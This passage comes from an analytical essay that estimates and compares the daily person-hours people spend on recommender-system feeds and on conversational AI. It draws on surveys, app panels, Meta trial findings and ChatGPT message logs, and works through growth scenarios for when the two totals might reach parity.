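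The work surveys suggest instead that 16 minutes is too low. If work alone accounts for 12 minutes per adult, only 4 remain for homework, recipes, medical questions, companionship and other personal uses, which seems too few. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. EMARKETER (2026) includes standalone chatbots, image generators and Google's AI Mode, but excludes AI embedded in other products, such as the summaries above search results or Meta AI inside Facebook. A worker who uses an assistant built into a spreadsheet would naturally report it to Bick, Blandin and Deming, but EMARKETER would leave it out. Workers may also overstate their use.

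According to EMARKETER, American adults spend 13 hours and 26 minutes a day with media of all kinds, and generative AI accounts for about 2% of that time. EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity* ranks it last among the activities the firm tracks. Adults spend 24 minutes a day on live televised sport, one and a half times as long as on generative AI, and nearly 80 minutes on traditional radio. They spend more than five hours on television overall, including streaming to a television set.

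The 2% is a share of total media time, not of the day, because EMARKETER counts multitasking twice. An hour on the phone in front of the television counts as one hour of phone and one hour of television. This inflates the 13 hours and 26 minutes but not the 16 minutes. Neither figure measures full attention, since people can divide their attention between activities, as when someone asks a chatbot a question while half-watching a match.

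### How well people remember

Researchers have tested people's estimates of their media use against logs from their devices. Parry and colleagues combined 106 such comparisons in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021). The correlation between reported and logged use was about 0.38, which means that people's reports accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in logged use (0.38 squared is 0.14). The estimates were rarely accurate, and some were too high while others were too low.

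A low correlation is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to know whether heavy users are unhappier, because many of the people who call themselves heavy users aren't. It matters less for a national total, which needs only the average to be right, because individual errors can cancel. They don't cancel if most people err in the same direction. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) compared users' answers with the company's logs and found that people overestimated their time on Facebook and underestimated their number of visits.

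People open feeds out of habit, in a queue or during an advertisement break, and forget most of the visits. When asked for a daily total, they guess from a general sense of being on the feed a lot, which can make the guess too high. A chatbot session usually starts with a purpose and often produces something, such as a letter, which should make it easier to recall. If so, surveys would overstate time on feeds more than time with chatbots, and the ratio of feed time to chatbot time would be too large.

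That is only a conjecture, because the studies in the meta-analysis predate ChatGPT and didn't test how well people remember time spent with it. People's estimates of their use at work could easily be wrong in the other direction, because they leave a chatbot open beside a document and go back and forth for hours. In Pew's survey, 8% of chatbot users said they used one "almost constantly", which can't be converted into minutes.

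People also can't report what they didn't notice. When Pew asked people whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, one in ten wasn't sure.

The errors can be large in a worldwide total. Meltwater and We Are Social's *Digital 2026* (2025), a marketing report, says the typical internet user spends more than 2.5 hours a day on social and video platforms, based on surveys of people online by the research firm GWI. Multiplied by the report's 6 billion internet users, that would be 15 billion hours a day, nearly twice Sensor Tower's total for apps and websites. Some of the excess may be real, such as Android use in China and video on televisions. But people who answer online surveys probably spend more time online than the average internet user, so multiplying their answers by 6 billion would overstate the total.

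A time diary deals with part of the problem. Researchers ask people to go through a single day in order and report what they were doing, rather than estimate a total. The entries have to fit into 24 hours, which limits how far anyone can overstate the time spent on one activity. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer takes each person through the previous day and records the main activity at each point. Many European countries use diaries divided into ten-minute slots, with room for a second activity alongside the main one.

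Time diaries work well for long activities, such as watching a film, but badly for brief ones. Suppose someone cooks from six until seven, looks at Instagram five times for two minutes each, and spends one minute asking a chatbot how long to boil an egg. The diary will list the whole hour as cooking. If the person remembers to enter Instagram as a second activity in one ten-minute slot, the diary will record ten minutes of Instagram, which happens to be correct, but still no time with the chatbot.

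The loss is greater at work, because a general time diary usually records the whole job as a single activity. An entry that reads "work, nine to five" would not show the 27 minutes that Bick, Blandin and Deming's figures imply.

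## Company, court and message-log figures

Companies that run feeds and chatbots log every video and message on their servers, so they can measure use without sampling phones or relying on people's memories. They publish only small parts of these logs, usually when announcing a milestone or reporting results to investors. More detail comes from a lawsuit that made some of Meta's internal figures public and from OpenAI's study of its ChatGPT users' messages.

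### Watch time on YouTube and TikTok

The figure of a billion hours a day that Vendrov and Nixon used for YouTube was already old in 2019. Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, announced in *You know what's cool?*, a 2017 post on the company's blog, that viewers had reached it the year before. Goodrow explained that YouTube had decided some years earlier to judge videos by how long people watched them, because time seemed a better sign of enjoyment than the number of views. So the figure measures something YouTube had been trying to increase.

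YouTube's total must now be well above a billion hours a day. Sensor Tower estimates that people spent 283 billion hours on the YouTube website in 2025, or about 775 million a day, and that covers only browsers in 56 countries. The app and televisions would need to add only about 225 million hours a day to reach the old figure of a billion, and YouTube's app is one of the two social apps where people spend the most time.

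Writers also often cite the claim that 70% of YouTube viewing came from recommendations. Quartz, relying on the technology site CNET, reported that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, gave that figure at the CES trade show in 2018. The forum argument about YouTube's control of information uses 70% of a billion hours to get 700 million hours a day.

The 70% overstates narrow mediated time if Mohan counted views of connected content as recommendations. For example, someone who subscribes to a cooking channel may open YouTube, see the channel's new video at the top of the home page and play it. The recommender put the video there, but the viewer had chosen the channel and might have looked for the video anyway. The share has probably also changed since 2018, because YouTube has added Shorts, a feed of short videos much like TikTok's.

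Mohan also said that recommendations kept people on phones watching for more than an hour at a time, on average. The hour is a measurement, but Quartz reported no comparison with viewers who got no recommendations, so it is unclear whether recommendations caused it.

For TikTok, a similar share comes from trial testimony. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the American competition regulator's claim that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. To decide which apps compete with Facebook, the court examined how people use each one. It found that people spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in the For You feed, where an algorithm picks each video by predicting what the user will most want to see next. TikTok had more than 170 million American users a month at the start of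 2025, but calculating total hours would also require the average time per user.

### Meta's daily users

Meta reports how many people use at least one of its apps on an average day. It reported 3.56 billion for March 2026 (Meta, 2026), 3.60 billion for June in its second-quarter results, and 3.64 billion for September in its third-quarter results.

These daily figures don't fit the formula for person-hours. The "family" of apps includes Messenger and WhatsApp as well as Facebook and Instagram, so someone who sends one WhatsApp message counts the same as someone who watches Reels for three hours. At the trial, both the FTC and Meta accepted that WhatsApp didn't belong in the same market as Facebook.

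Instagram's own figure is more useful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that it reached 2 billion daily users in the second quarter of 2026, according to WTOP News' *Meta shares drop as Q2 profit declines due to legal expenses* (2026). He didn't give an average time. But every ten minutes that 2 billion people spend on Instagram add up to 333 million hours, slightly more than the 315 million a day that Sensor Tower estimated for all generative AI apps and websites in 2025. (For Threads, Zuckerberg gave only a monthly figure, 500 million.)

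### How much of Facebook a recommender chooses

Besides users and minutes, the formula needs the share of time that the system mediates. To find it, we would break down the time people spend in an app by screen and count only the time on screens where software chose or ordered what they saw. Feeds and Reels count, while private messages mostly don't. For the narrow sense, we would then remove time spent on connected content.

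The court drew on Meta's internal tables of time by screen. In January 2025, viewing content from friends made up 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Those shares had fallen over the previous two years by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram, so they were about 22% and 11% in early 2023. Over the same two years, Reels' share of time more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

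The court described Reels as entirely unconnected content and found that Americans spend most of their Instagram time watching them. Sensor Tower's figure for American Android phones was lower, at 46%, perhaps because iPhone owners watch more Reels than Android owners. Sensor Tower could also easily have missed the Reels that Instagram mixes into its feed, its Explore page and users' profiles.

The 83% of Facebook time left after subtracting the 17% includes time with groups the user joined and pages the user follows, as well as content the recommender found. It is therefore an upper limit on narrow mediated time for Facebook. The upper limit for Instagram is 93%, and its lower limit is 50% if the court was right about Reels.

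Another set of figures seems to point the other way. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives the sources of the posts that Americans see in Facebook's Feed, the list of posts in the middle of the home page:

| Source of the post | Share of views, Jan–Mar 2026 | Share of views, Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the user joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Pages and people the user follows | 14.7% | 14.8% |
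| Unconnected sources | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other, including events and logging discrepancies | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Meta counted 48.1% of views in the first quarter as coming from connected sources, nearly three times the 17% in the court's opinion. Most of the gap arises because the 17% covers only friends, while the 48.1% also includes groups and followed accounts. Meta's figure for friends alone is 19.2%.

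The two sources also measure different things. Meta's report counts views in Feed and leaves out Watch, Marketplace and other parts of the app, whereas the 17% is a share of all time spent on Facebook. Meta counts a view whenever a post appears in Feed, however briefly, so a photograph someone scrolls past in a second counts as much as a video they watch for a minute.

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose a woman sees 100 posts in her Feed: 50 connected posts (20 of them from friends) for four seconds each, 40 recommended videos for 12 seconds each, and 10 miscellaneous posts for four seconds each. Connected posts make up 50% of her views but only 28% of her 12 minutes in Feed. If she then watches Reels from strangers for another 12 minutes, connected posts fall to 14% of her time on Facebook, and friends' posts to under 6%.

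With so many differences, 17% and 19.2% are so close partly by luck. Even within Feed, the court had two figures for friends' posts. In one, original posts from friends were less than 15% of what users see. In Meta's table from January 2025, the share was 25%, which the court thought might include things friends had reshared.

Meta had reason to play down friends' posts at trial and to emphasize them in its public report. The FTC argued that Facebook dominates a market for keeping up with friends, so Meta benefited at trial from showing that friends' posts had become a minor part of the app. In its public report, Meta writes that "by far, the most common experience" in Feed is to see posts that contain no links and come from friends or from groups the user has joined. Its own table doesn't support this, since such posts had 33.0% of views in the first quarter, against 38.8% for posts without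 links that came from unconnected sources. The order was the same in the second quarter, though the gap narrowed to about two points.

The court's figures are probably more reliable than those in Meta's quarterly report, even though Meta supplied the documents. The FTC's lawyers and expert witness had strong reason to challenge a misleading number, and witnesses answered questions about the figures in court. No one outside Meta has a comparable chance to question the quarterly report.

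Neither source shows how much of people's time on Facebook goes to unranked content. Facebook ranks friends' posts too, and someone with 400 friends and 30 groups sees only the small share of their posts that Facebook ranks near the top. The 17% of time spent on friends' content therefore belongs mostly in broad mediated time, along with time spent on groups and followed pages. The exceptions are visits users direct themselves, such as opening a friend's profile to look through old photographs.

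Advertisements belong in the count too, though Meta's report leaves them out. Meta auctions the ad slots in each user's feed, favors ads the user seems likely to find interesting, and adjusts how many ads each person sees. Withholding all ads from a small group of Facebook users increased their time on the site by 7%.

These shares measure different things, but together they narrow the range. In the narrow sense, somewhat over half of the time on Instagram and perhaps 70% of the time on TikTok and YouTube goes to content that a recommender put forward. In the broad sense, the share is higher on all three, and for the feeds themselves it must be close to 100%.

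### Time or users

Free apps have no sales to add up, so the court also had to choose another way to measure their size, and it preferred total time spent to number of users. Most Americans use several of these apps, so user counts make them all look about the same size. More time also brings in more advertising revenue, and the companies mostly use time to compare themselves with one another. But the court accepted that time exaggerates the importance of video apps, because watching a video takes longer than scrolling past a picture, so it checked its results against daily and monthly user counts.

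Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube. Without YouTube, the FTC's expert estimated Meta's share at 54% of time, 59% of monthly users and 62% of daily users. Meta's share of time in that same market was 42% according to outside data that Meta ordinarily uses in its business, though the court gave those data less weight because of several known inaccuracies. The two estimates of time differ by 12 percentage points for five apps in one country, even though both sides had experts and years to prepare. An estimate for the whole world is unlikely to be more accurate.

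The court's reservation about video applies more strongly to comparing feeds with chatbots. People usually spend more time on a video feed as it improves, but they may spend less time on a chatbot as it becomes more useful, if it takes one minute to answer a question that used to require ten minutes of browsing.

### The messages people send to ChatGPT

The best company evidence on ChatGPT use is a count of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported the number sent each day from the product's launch in November 2022. Six of the seven researchers had positions at OpenAI. The seventh, David Deming, also worked on the survey that estimated Americans use generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours.

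The total is an exact count of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). People sent an average of 451 million messages a day in the week ending 26 June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in the week ending 26 June 2025, nearly six times as many. The count leaves out OpenAI's business and university plans and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so it understates the use of ChatGPT as a whole and greatly understates the use of conversational AI.

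To learn what the messages were about, the researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations. After software removed personal details, a language model sorted each message into categories such as work or non-work, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher saw any of the text. The team tested the method by comparing the model's classifications with people's on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

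The sample excludes people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, said they were under 18, or used ChatGPT without logging in. It also excludes deleted conversations and banned accounts. Teenagers are a notable omission, since about three in ten American teenagers use a chatbot every day. The exclusions affect the breakdown by subject but not the total of 2,627 million.

In June 2025, about 27% of messages were for paid work, down from 47% a year earlier. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and writing and looking for information made up about 24% each. Programming made up 4.2%, while relationships and personal reflection together made up 1.9%.

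These percentages may not match shares of time. The researchers took one message from each sampled conversation and weighted the results by each day's volume, but they don't mention correcting for conversation length. A conversation of fifty messages therefore seems to count the same as a conversation of two. If people who confide in a chatbot tend to have long conversations, these could account for well over 1.9% of the hours.

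### From messages to hours

Chatterji and colleagues counted messages but didn't measure time, so the conversion to hours needs an assumption about how long each message takes, including the typing, the wait and the reading of the reply. At one minute per message:

2,627 million × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 44 million person-hours a day

Half a minute per message would give 22 million hours, and three minutes would give 131 million. The range is wide because some messages take much longer than others. One example in the study is a user who asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more". That second message takes two seconds to write, and the answer takes perhaps twenty to read. Someone who pastes in a four-page contract and asks for a summary could spend ten minutes on the reply.

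A minute is a reasonable estimate for writing an ordinary question and reading the answer. A person who types 40 words a minute and reads 240 would take about 22 seconds to write a 15-word question and 50 seconds to read a 200-word answer. Many people skim, though, and in two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text they supplied, so they may paste most of the message instead of typing it.

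Records of how long real sessions last would be better than guesses about typing speed. The closest panel estimate is that each user of the ChatGPT app spent about 194 minutes a month on it in early 2025, or 6.5 minutes a day. With 700 million weekly users sending 2,627 million messages a day, each user sends an average of 3.75. Dividing 6.5 minutes by 3.75 messages gives about 1.7 minutes per message, or roughly 75 million hours a day across all messages.

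That division is only a rough guide because it combines monthly users of an app with weekly users of the whole service. Monthly users include people who skip whole weeks and send fewer than 3.75 messages a day, which would make the true time per message longer. But a panel also counts minutes when the app is open and the user is looking elsewhere, which would make it shorter. On balance, half a minute per message looks too short and one to three minutes seems likely, which puts the consumer total for June 2025 between 44 and 131 million hours a day.

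Even at three minutes per message, the total is only about an eighth of the billion hours a day that YouTube viewing had reached in 2016. The average message would have had to take nearly 23 minutes to match that.

The message logs are hard to reconcile with the time Americans report spending on AI at work. The survey that Deming worked on implies an average of about 12 minutes a day per American adult in August 2025, or about 54 million hours a day in total. In June, ChatGPT's consumer users worldwide sent 716 million work messages a day, which would take 36 million hours at three minutes each. Even if Americans had sent all of those messages, each would have had to take four and a half minutes to account for the hours in the survey.

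Some of the difference must come from business subscriptions, Microsoft's Copilot and programming tools, none of which are in the logs. The classifier may also label general questions that people ask on the job as non-work. Survey respondents may count time spent rewriting a chatbot's draft in another program, which ChatGPT's logs don't record.

Messages are also becoming a less consistent measure of attention. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, and users create 1.5 billion images a week. A spoken conversation can include dozens of messages of a few words each. An image request takes moments to write, and the user may do something else while waiting.

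### User counts since the study

OpenAI has more recently reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's summary of a Bloomberg report. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 200 million in August 2024.

In July 2025 the 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or nearly 26 each. If 1.2 billion people sent messages at the same rate, they would send about 4.4 billion a day. Those messages would take 37 million hours a day at half a minute each, 73 million at one minute and 220 million at three.

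Messages per user have probably increased, however. Total messages grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, while weekly users grew about three and a half times between August 2024 and July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up earlier send more messages than newer users, and that every group has sent more over time. They attribute this to better models and to people gradually discovering new uses.

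OpenAI has since reported that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's blog post. If the whole user base had increased its rate by half since July 2025, the total would be 6.6 billion messages a day, or 110 million hours at a minute each. But the 50% may leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT. For example, if one new user sends two messages a day and another sends six, the average is four. If the first quits and the second carries on as before, the average among remaining users rises by 50% to six, though nobody is sending more. ChatGPT has also added 500 million weekly users since the study, many of whom are new and presumably send fewer messages than the early enthusiasts.

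### Undefined terms

Companies choose which figures to publish, and an accurate figure can still mislead if it leaves a term undefined. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion "active users", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). TechWeb's account describes them as users of OpenAI's models, which could include people who never open ChatGPT. ChatGPT didn't pass a billion *weekly* users until August, so the July figure was probably a monthly count or a count across several products.

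OpenAI also changed which users it included in its paying total between announcements. In February 2026 it reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users. In December it reported more than 100 million paying users, which combines the two groups. Paying users therefore grew from about 59 million to 100 million, rather than doubling from 50 million.

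Companies also tend to report growth when it is fastest. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said it had gained about 100 million weekly users in each of two successive 30-day periods and reached 1.2 billion. OpenAI had already cited that total by late September. Another two months at that pace would have brought it to about 1.4 billion by early December, but OpenAI was still reporting more than 1.2 billion then. Growth may have slowed, or OpenAI may have repeated an old figure.

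Meta did define its terms for Muse, the personal AI agent it launched in August 2026. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told analysts more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, and that about 25% of them use it on any given day. Muse therefore had about 2.5 million daily users, although the headline gave the 10 million figure.

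OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* is publicity for the company's own study, though it is more careful than most publicity. It describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, whereas the main sample in the paper has about 1.1 million. The larger number may come from a second sample of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users. OpenAI presents the results as support for its belief that access to AI should be "a basic right". The announcement doesn't mention hours, and neither it nor the user milestones give the number of people who use ChatGPT on an average day, which is needed to calculate person-hours.

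Fry said at a dinner hosted by OpenAI that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI counts each question that triggers a web search, so one conversation can add several, and OpenAI didn't give the source, period or countries for the Google figure. The marketing-software company Ahrefs had estimated about 12% from mid-2025 data. ChatGPT's share may have risen that much in a year, or OpenAI and Ahrefs may have counted different things.

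## Combining the estimates of hours

Panels, surveys and message logs give different estimates of how long people spend with each kind of system, but in every combination of them, people spend much more time with recommender systems than with conversational AI. The table gives low, central and high worldwide estimates for both.

| Estimate | Hours a day | Kind of source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
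| Recommender systems, low | 3.4 billion | App panel, 2025, and court findings | Recommended content takes half the time in social apps, and browsers and televisions add nothing |
| Recommender systems, central | 8 billion | App and web panels, 2025 | Software ranked everything people saw on social apps and sites |
| Recommender systems, high | 15 billion | Online surveys, 2025 | All 6 billion internet users behave like people who answer online surveys |
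| Conversational AI, low | 44 million | ChatGPT message logs, June 2025 | A message takes one minute, and no other chatbot counts |
| Conversational AI, central | 455 million | App and web panels, 2026 | A projected half-year of app use and one quarter of web use fit together |
| Conversational AI, high | 640 million | Company user count and a forecast, 2026 | ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users average 32 minutes a day |

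The central estimates give a ratio of about 18 hours on recommender systems to 1 hour on conversational AI. The extreme estimates give ratios from 5 to 1 up to 340 to 1, but this range is much wider than the real uncertainty. The 340 comes from dividing the hours in a survey of everything people do on social platforms by the hours in a log of only one company's consumer product.

The high figure for AI uses the 32 minutes from EMARKETER's forecast for Americans who use generative AI, and it is probably too high for the world. Advertising Week's *Is AI Cannibalising the Web It Was Built On?* describes a panel of British phones in which 17.6% of users opened ChatGPT in September 2025. Most of them spent less than 30 minutes on it that month, or under a minute a day.

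### Which ratios compare like with like

Of the worldwide ratios that include both websites and apps, only Sensor Tower's 25 to 1 uses figures from a single year. The 18 to 1 and 15 to 1 ratios combine figures from 2025 and 2026.

A university panel offers a partial check. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed desktop browsing recorded by the National Internet Observatory. Social media took 25.3% of the time and language-model tools 2.9%, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Sensor Tower's figures for websites alone gave 6.5 to 1. The two ratios are reasonably close, given that one panel covers American desktops and the other covers browsers in 56 countries.

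The gap is narrower among the young. Users under 30 spent 13% of their desktop time on YouTube and 3% on ChatGPT, or a little over four hours to one. (Gmail alone took 16.4% of everyone's time, so this panel may also be counting tabs that people leave open.)

Neither web ratio applies to phones, where Sensor Tower's ratio was 52 to 1. The choice of device changes the result more than any other single assumption: treating phone apps as representative of all use gives a ratio eight times as high as treating websites that way. The assumed time per ChatGPT message matters nearly as much, since three minutes gives six times as many hours as half a minute, but it affects only estimates from message logs because panels time sessions directly.

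### What the definitions change

Changing the definition of mediated time has a smaller effect. Taking 60% as a rough average share for recommended content across the big platforms, and keeping to Sensor Tower's 2025 data:

| What counts as recommender time | Hours a day | Ratio to generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended content only | 4.8 billion | 15 to 1 |
| Everything ranked | 8 billion at most | 25 to 1 |
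| Everything ranked, with search, streaming and shopping | 8.4 billion | 27 to 1 |

(The first ratio matches the mixed-year 15 to 1 only by chance.)

The figures for the last row are old or partial. Google searches added about 90 million hours a day in 2021, and Netflix added 140 million in 2017. For shopping, Lazer and colleagues found that Amazon took 3.0% of desktop time, or about 12 hours for every 100 on social media. People spend 1.2 billion hours a day on social websites, so at that ratio shopping adds roughly 140 million.

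Netflix is a poor stand-in for all of streaming, and the shopping figure excludes apps. But even if the true addition were ten times as large, the ratio would rise only to 37 to 1.

### Assistants inside search and social apps

People now use language models inside many products they open for other reasons. Google shows short generated answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results, and its AI Mode lets people search by conversation. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported more than 1 billion for AI Mode and 950 million for the separate Gemini app in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The app had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

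Social apps have assistants too. Zuckerberg claimed in 2025 that a billion people were using Meta AI across the company's apps, according to eNCA. He has since said that people use it most on WhatsApp, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. In June 2026, more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video.

Most of these are monthly counts, but Google reported only 75 million daily users for AI Mode in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. If 200 million people now use AI Mode on a given day for three minutes each, as many use Meta AI for as long, and 1.25 billion people spend a minute a day reading AI Overviews, the total is about 41 million hours a day. That is less than a tenth of the 455 million hours spent in standalone products. These inputs are guesses,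 but embedded assistants would come close to the standalone ones in hours only if the guesses were far too low.

The simplest rule is to classify this time by what the person is doing. Time spent putting questions to AI Mode, Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat or Ask YouTube counts as conversational AI and should be subtracted from the search, messaging or social total. Time spent watching the video before and after the question still counts toward YouTube. AI Overviews are harder to classify, because a model writes the answer but the user never opened an assistant. They could be counted separately or left in the search total.

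App panels can't apply this rule because they record which app is open, so they count time spent asking Ask YouTube a question in the social total. Moving all 41 million hours to the AI total would lower the ratio from 18 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

Language models also help rank the posts in feeds. Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Will Create An 'Infinite' Instagram* (2026) reports that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram. The model analyzes features such as topic and tone, and the ranking system uses the results. Meta's January company post, *2026*, claims that hundreds of millions of people watch AI-translated videos every day. Zuckerberg expects AI-generated images and videos to become a third source of Instagram posts, alongside posts from accounts people follow and recommended posts.

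All of this is still feed time, since the viewer isn't asking anything. Counting it as AI time too would badly distort the comparison. If Instagram's 2 billion daily users averaged half an hour each (an invented figure), double counting their time would add a billion hours to the AI total, raising it from 455 million to nearly 1.5 billion. The ratio of feed time to AI time would fall from 18:1 to between 5:1 and 6:1, even though chatbot use hadn't changed.

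When someone uses a recommender system on one device and conversational AI on another at once, they are spending time on both, so the hour can count toward both, as it does in EMARKETER's media totals.

### How time moves among feeds

Measured hours don't show how much time people would get back if a service disappeared, because people may open another one instead. The US District Court for the District of Columbia heard unusually good evidence on this in the case against Meta. John List, an expert witness for Meta, tracked how long 6,000 people spent in each app on their phones. After four weeks, he offered a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and paid the rest a fixed weekly sum. The group offered $4 an hour cut its time on the app by about two-thirds.

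More of the freed time went to YouTube than to any other app, leaving aside the phone's browser. But a popular app would gain some of that time anyway, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the experiment. Among people paid to use Facebook less, Instagram had a ratio of 4, TikTok 2.7, YouTube 2.1 and Snapchat 1.9. Among those paid to use Instagram less, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat all had ratios between 2.1 and 2.7.

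No other app, including any chatbot apps on those phones, had a ratio much above 1. The browser reached 1.6 in the Instagram group, and people could have spent some of that browser time on chatbot websites.

Outages produced similar shifts. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends and Facebook 10% or 12% more, depending on the measurement.

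India's 2020 ban on TikTok is more informative about lasting habits. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. List compared this with a weighted average of other countries whose use had matched India's before the ban, in which time on Facebook hadn't changed and time on Instagram had risen about 25%.

Most of this evidence came from Meta, which wanted to show that it had strong competitors. The court still found it convincing, though it accepted that outages are brief and that India is a different market. The percentages don't show how much of the time people had spent on TikTok went to things other than feeds. But they make it likely that total feed time is much steadier than the time spent on any one app, and that losing TikTok would reduce feed time by less than the hours people spend on it.

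### What chatbot time replaces

Chatbots seem more likely to take time from search than from feeds. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Lam found that people made substantially fewer Google searches starting about 20 weeks after they adopted a language model. They also visited fewer small websites, but their use of social media, Reddit and Wikipedia didn't change. On the British phones, weekly Google searches fell by 19% once people used ChatGPT for more than about an hour a week.

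Other studies found different results for search. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who adopted language models briefly searched more and went on visiting a wider range of websites. It concluded that the models are "not yet primarily substitutes for search". Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, found no fall in Google use after people first tried ChatGPT.

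Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Gholami and colleagues found a brief rise in searches around adoption, which is compatible with a fall that begins 20 weeks later. It is harder to explain why adopters visited more websites in one study and fewer small ones in the other.

Google's own figures don't show whether people who use ChatGPT heavily search less. Pichai said that AI Mode adds to the number of searches, and by October the company was reporting its fastest growth in queries for five years. But total queries can grow even if heavy ChatGPT users make fewer of them. Knowing that many people use both services doesn't settle this either, because, as Search Engine Journal explains, someone can remain a Google user while sending a growing share of certain questions to ChatGPT.

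*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) found that adopting ChatGPT increased the time households spent on leisure sites. The paper used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. UCLA Anderson Review lists gaming, social media and streaming among the activities that gained time. Total time on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT, did not change. The decreases in time were concentrated in categories like search and news.

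The effect is hard to believe, because leisure browsing rose by about 150 log points, or to roughly 4.5 times its size. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from everyone else in other ways, so Blank and colleagues scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021 was on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over, and used that score to predict adoption. A household one standard deviation higher on the score was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

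This method divides the difference in leisure browsing by the difference in adoption, which is 0.025. That is the same as multiplying by 40, so a gap in leisure browsing of only about 4% between higher-scoring and lower-scoring households would be enough to produce the result. Any part of the gap unrelated to adoption is multiplied too. For example, higher-scoring households may have done more schoolwork online in 2021 and less once classrooms reopened. The analysis controls for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, but a small remaining difference could still change the estimate substantially.

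They also had no data from phones, where people use feeds most, and none on the use of AI at work. A worker who drafts a report with a chatbot is probably replacing other work rather than time on TikTok, but we can't test that with the household records.

Worldwide totals show no sign that chatbots are reducing the time people spend on feeds. Time on social apps grew by 108.0 billion hours in 2025 and time on AI assistants grew by 30.3 billion, according to EMARKETER's chart of Sensor Tower data. Time on Instagram was still growing at a double-digit rate in the second quarter of 2026, Benzinga reported. These totals don't rule out that time on feeds would have grown faster without chatbots.

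### When the hours would be equal

If chatbot hours doubled every year while social media hours stayed flat, a ratio of 15 to 1 would disappear in about 3.9 years, because 2 multiplied by itself 3.9 times is 15. More generally:

**years to parity = ln(starting ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of chatbot hours ÷ yearly growth factor of social hours)**

Neither assumption matches recent data. Social apps gained 108 billion hours in 2025, an increase of about 4.5%. According to Sensor Tower's figures for early 2026, time in generative AI apps doubled over the year and time on AI websites grew 41%, for a combined increase of about 65%.

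| Yearly growth of chatbot hours | From 15 to 1, social flat | From 15 to 1, social up 4.5% a year | From 18 to 1, social up 4.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 65% | 5.4 years | 5.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 7.5 years | 8.0 years |
| 25% | 12.1 years | 15.1 years | 16.1 years |

The growth rate of chatbot hours matters far more than the starting ratio or the growth of social media. The ratio of social media hours to chatbot hours can also fall while the gap between them widens. In 2025, use of AI assistants grew several times over, but social apps still gained 78 billion more hours than AI assistants did.

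These dates are arithmetic, not forecasts, because each row assumes a constant growth rate for years. New products usually grow more slowly as they run out of new users. If chatbot hours grew 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 25% in the third and so on, they would level off at less than five times their starting point and never reach parity. Growth could also speed up, for instance if people began talking aloud with assistants for much of the day.

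Parity would require people to spend as long with chatbots as they now spend in social apps, about 1.7 hours a day. Users of the ChatGPT app currently average about seven minutes a day.

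## Counts of ranking decisions and optimization power

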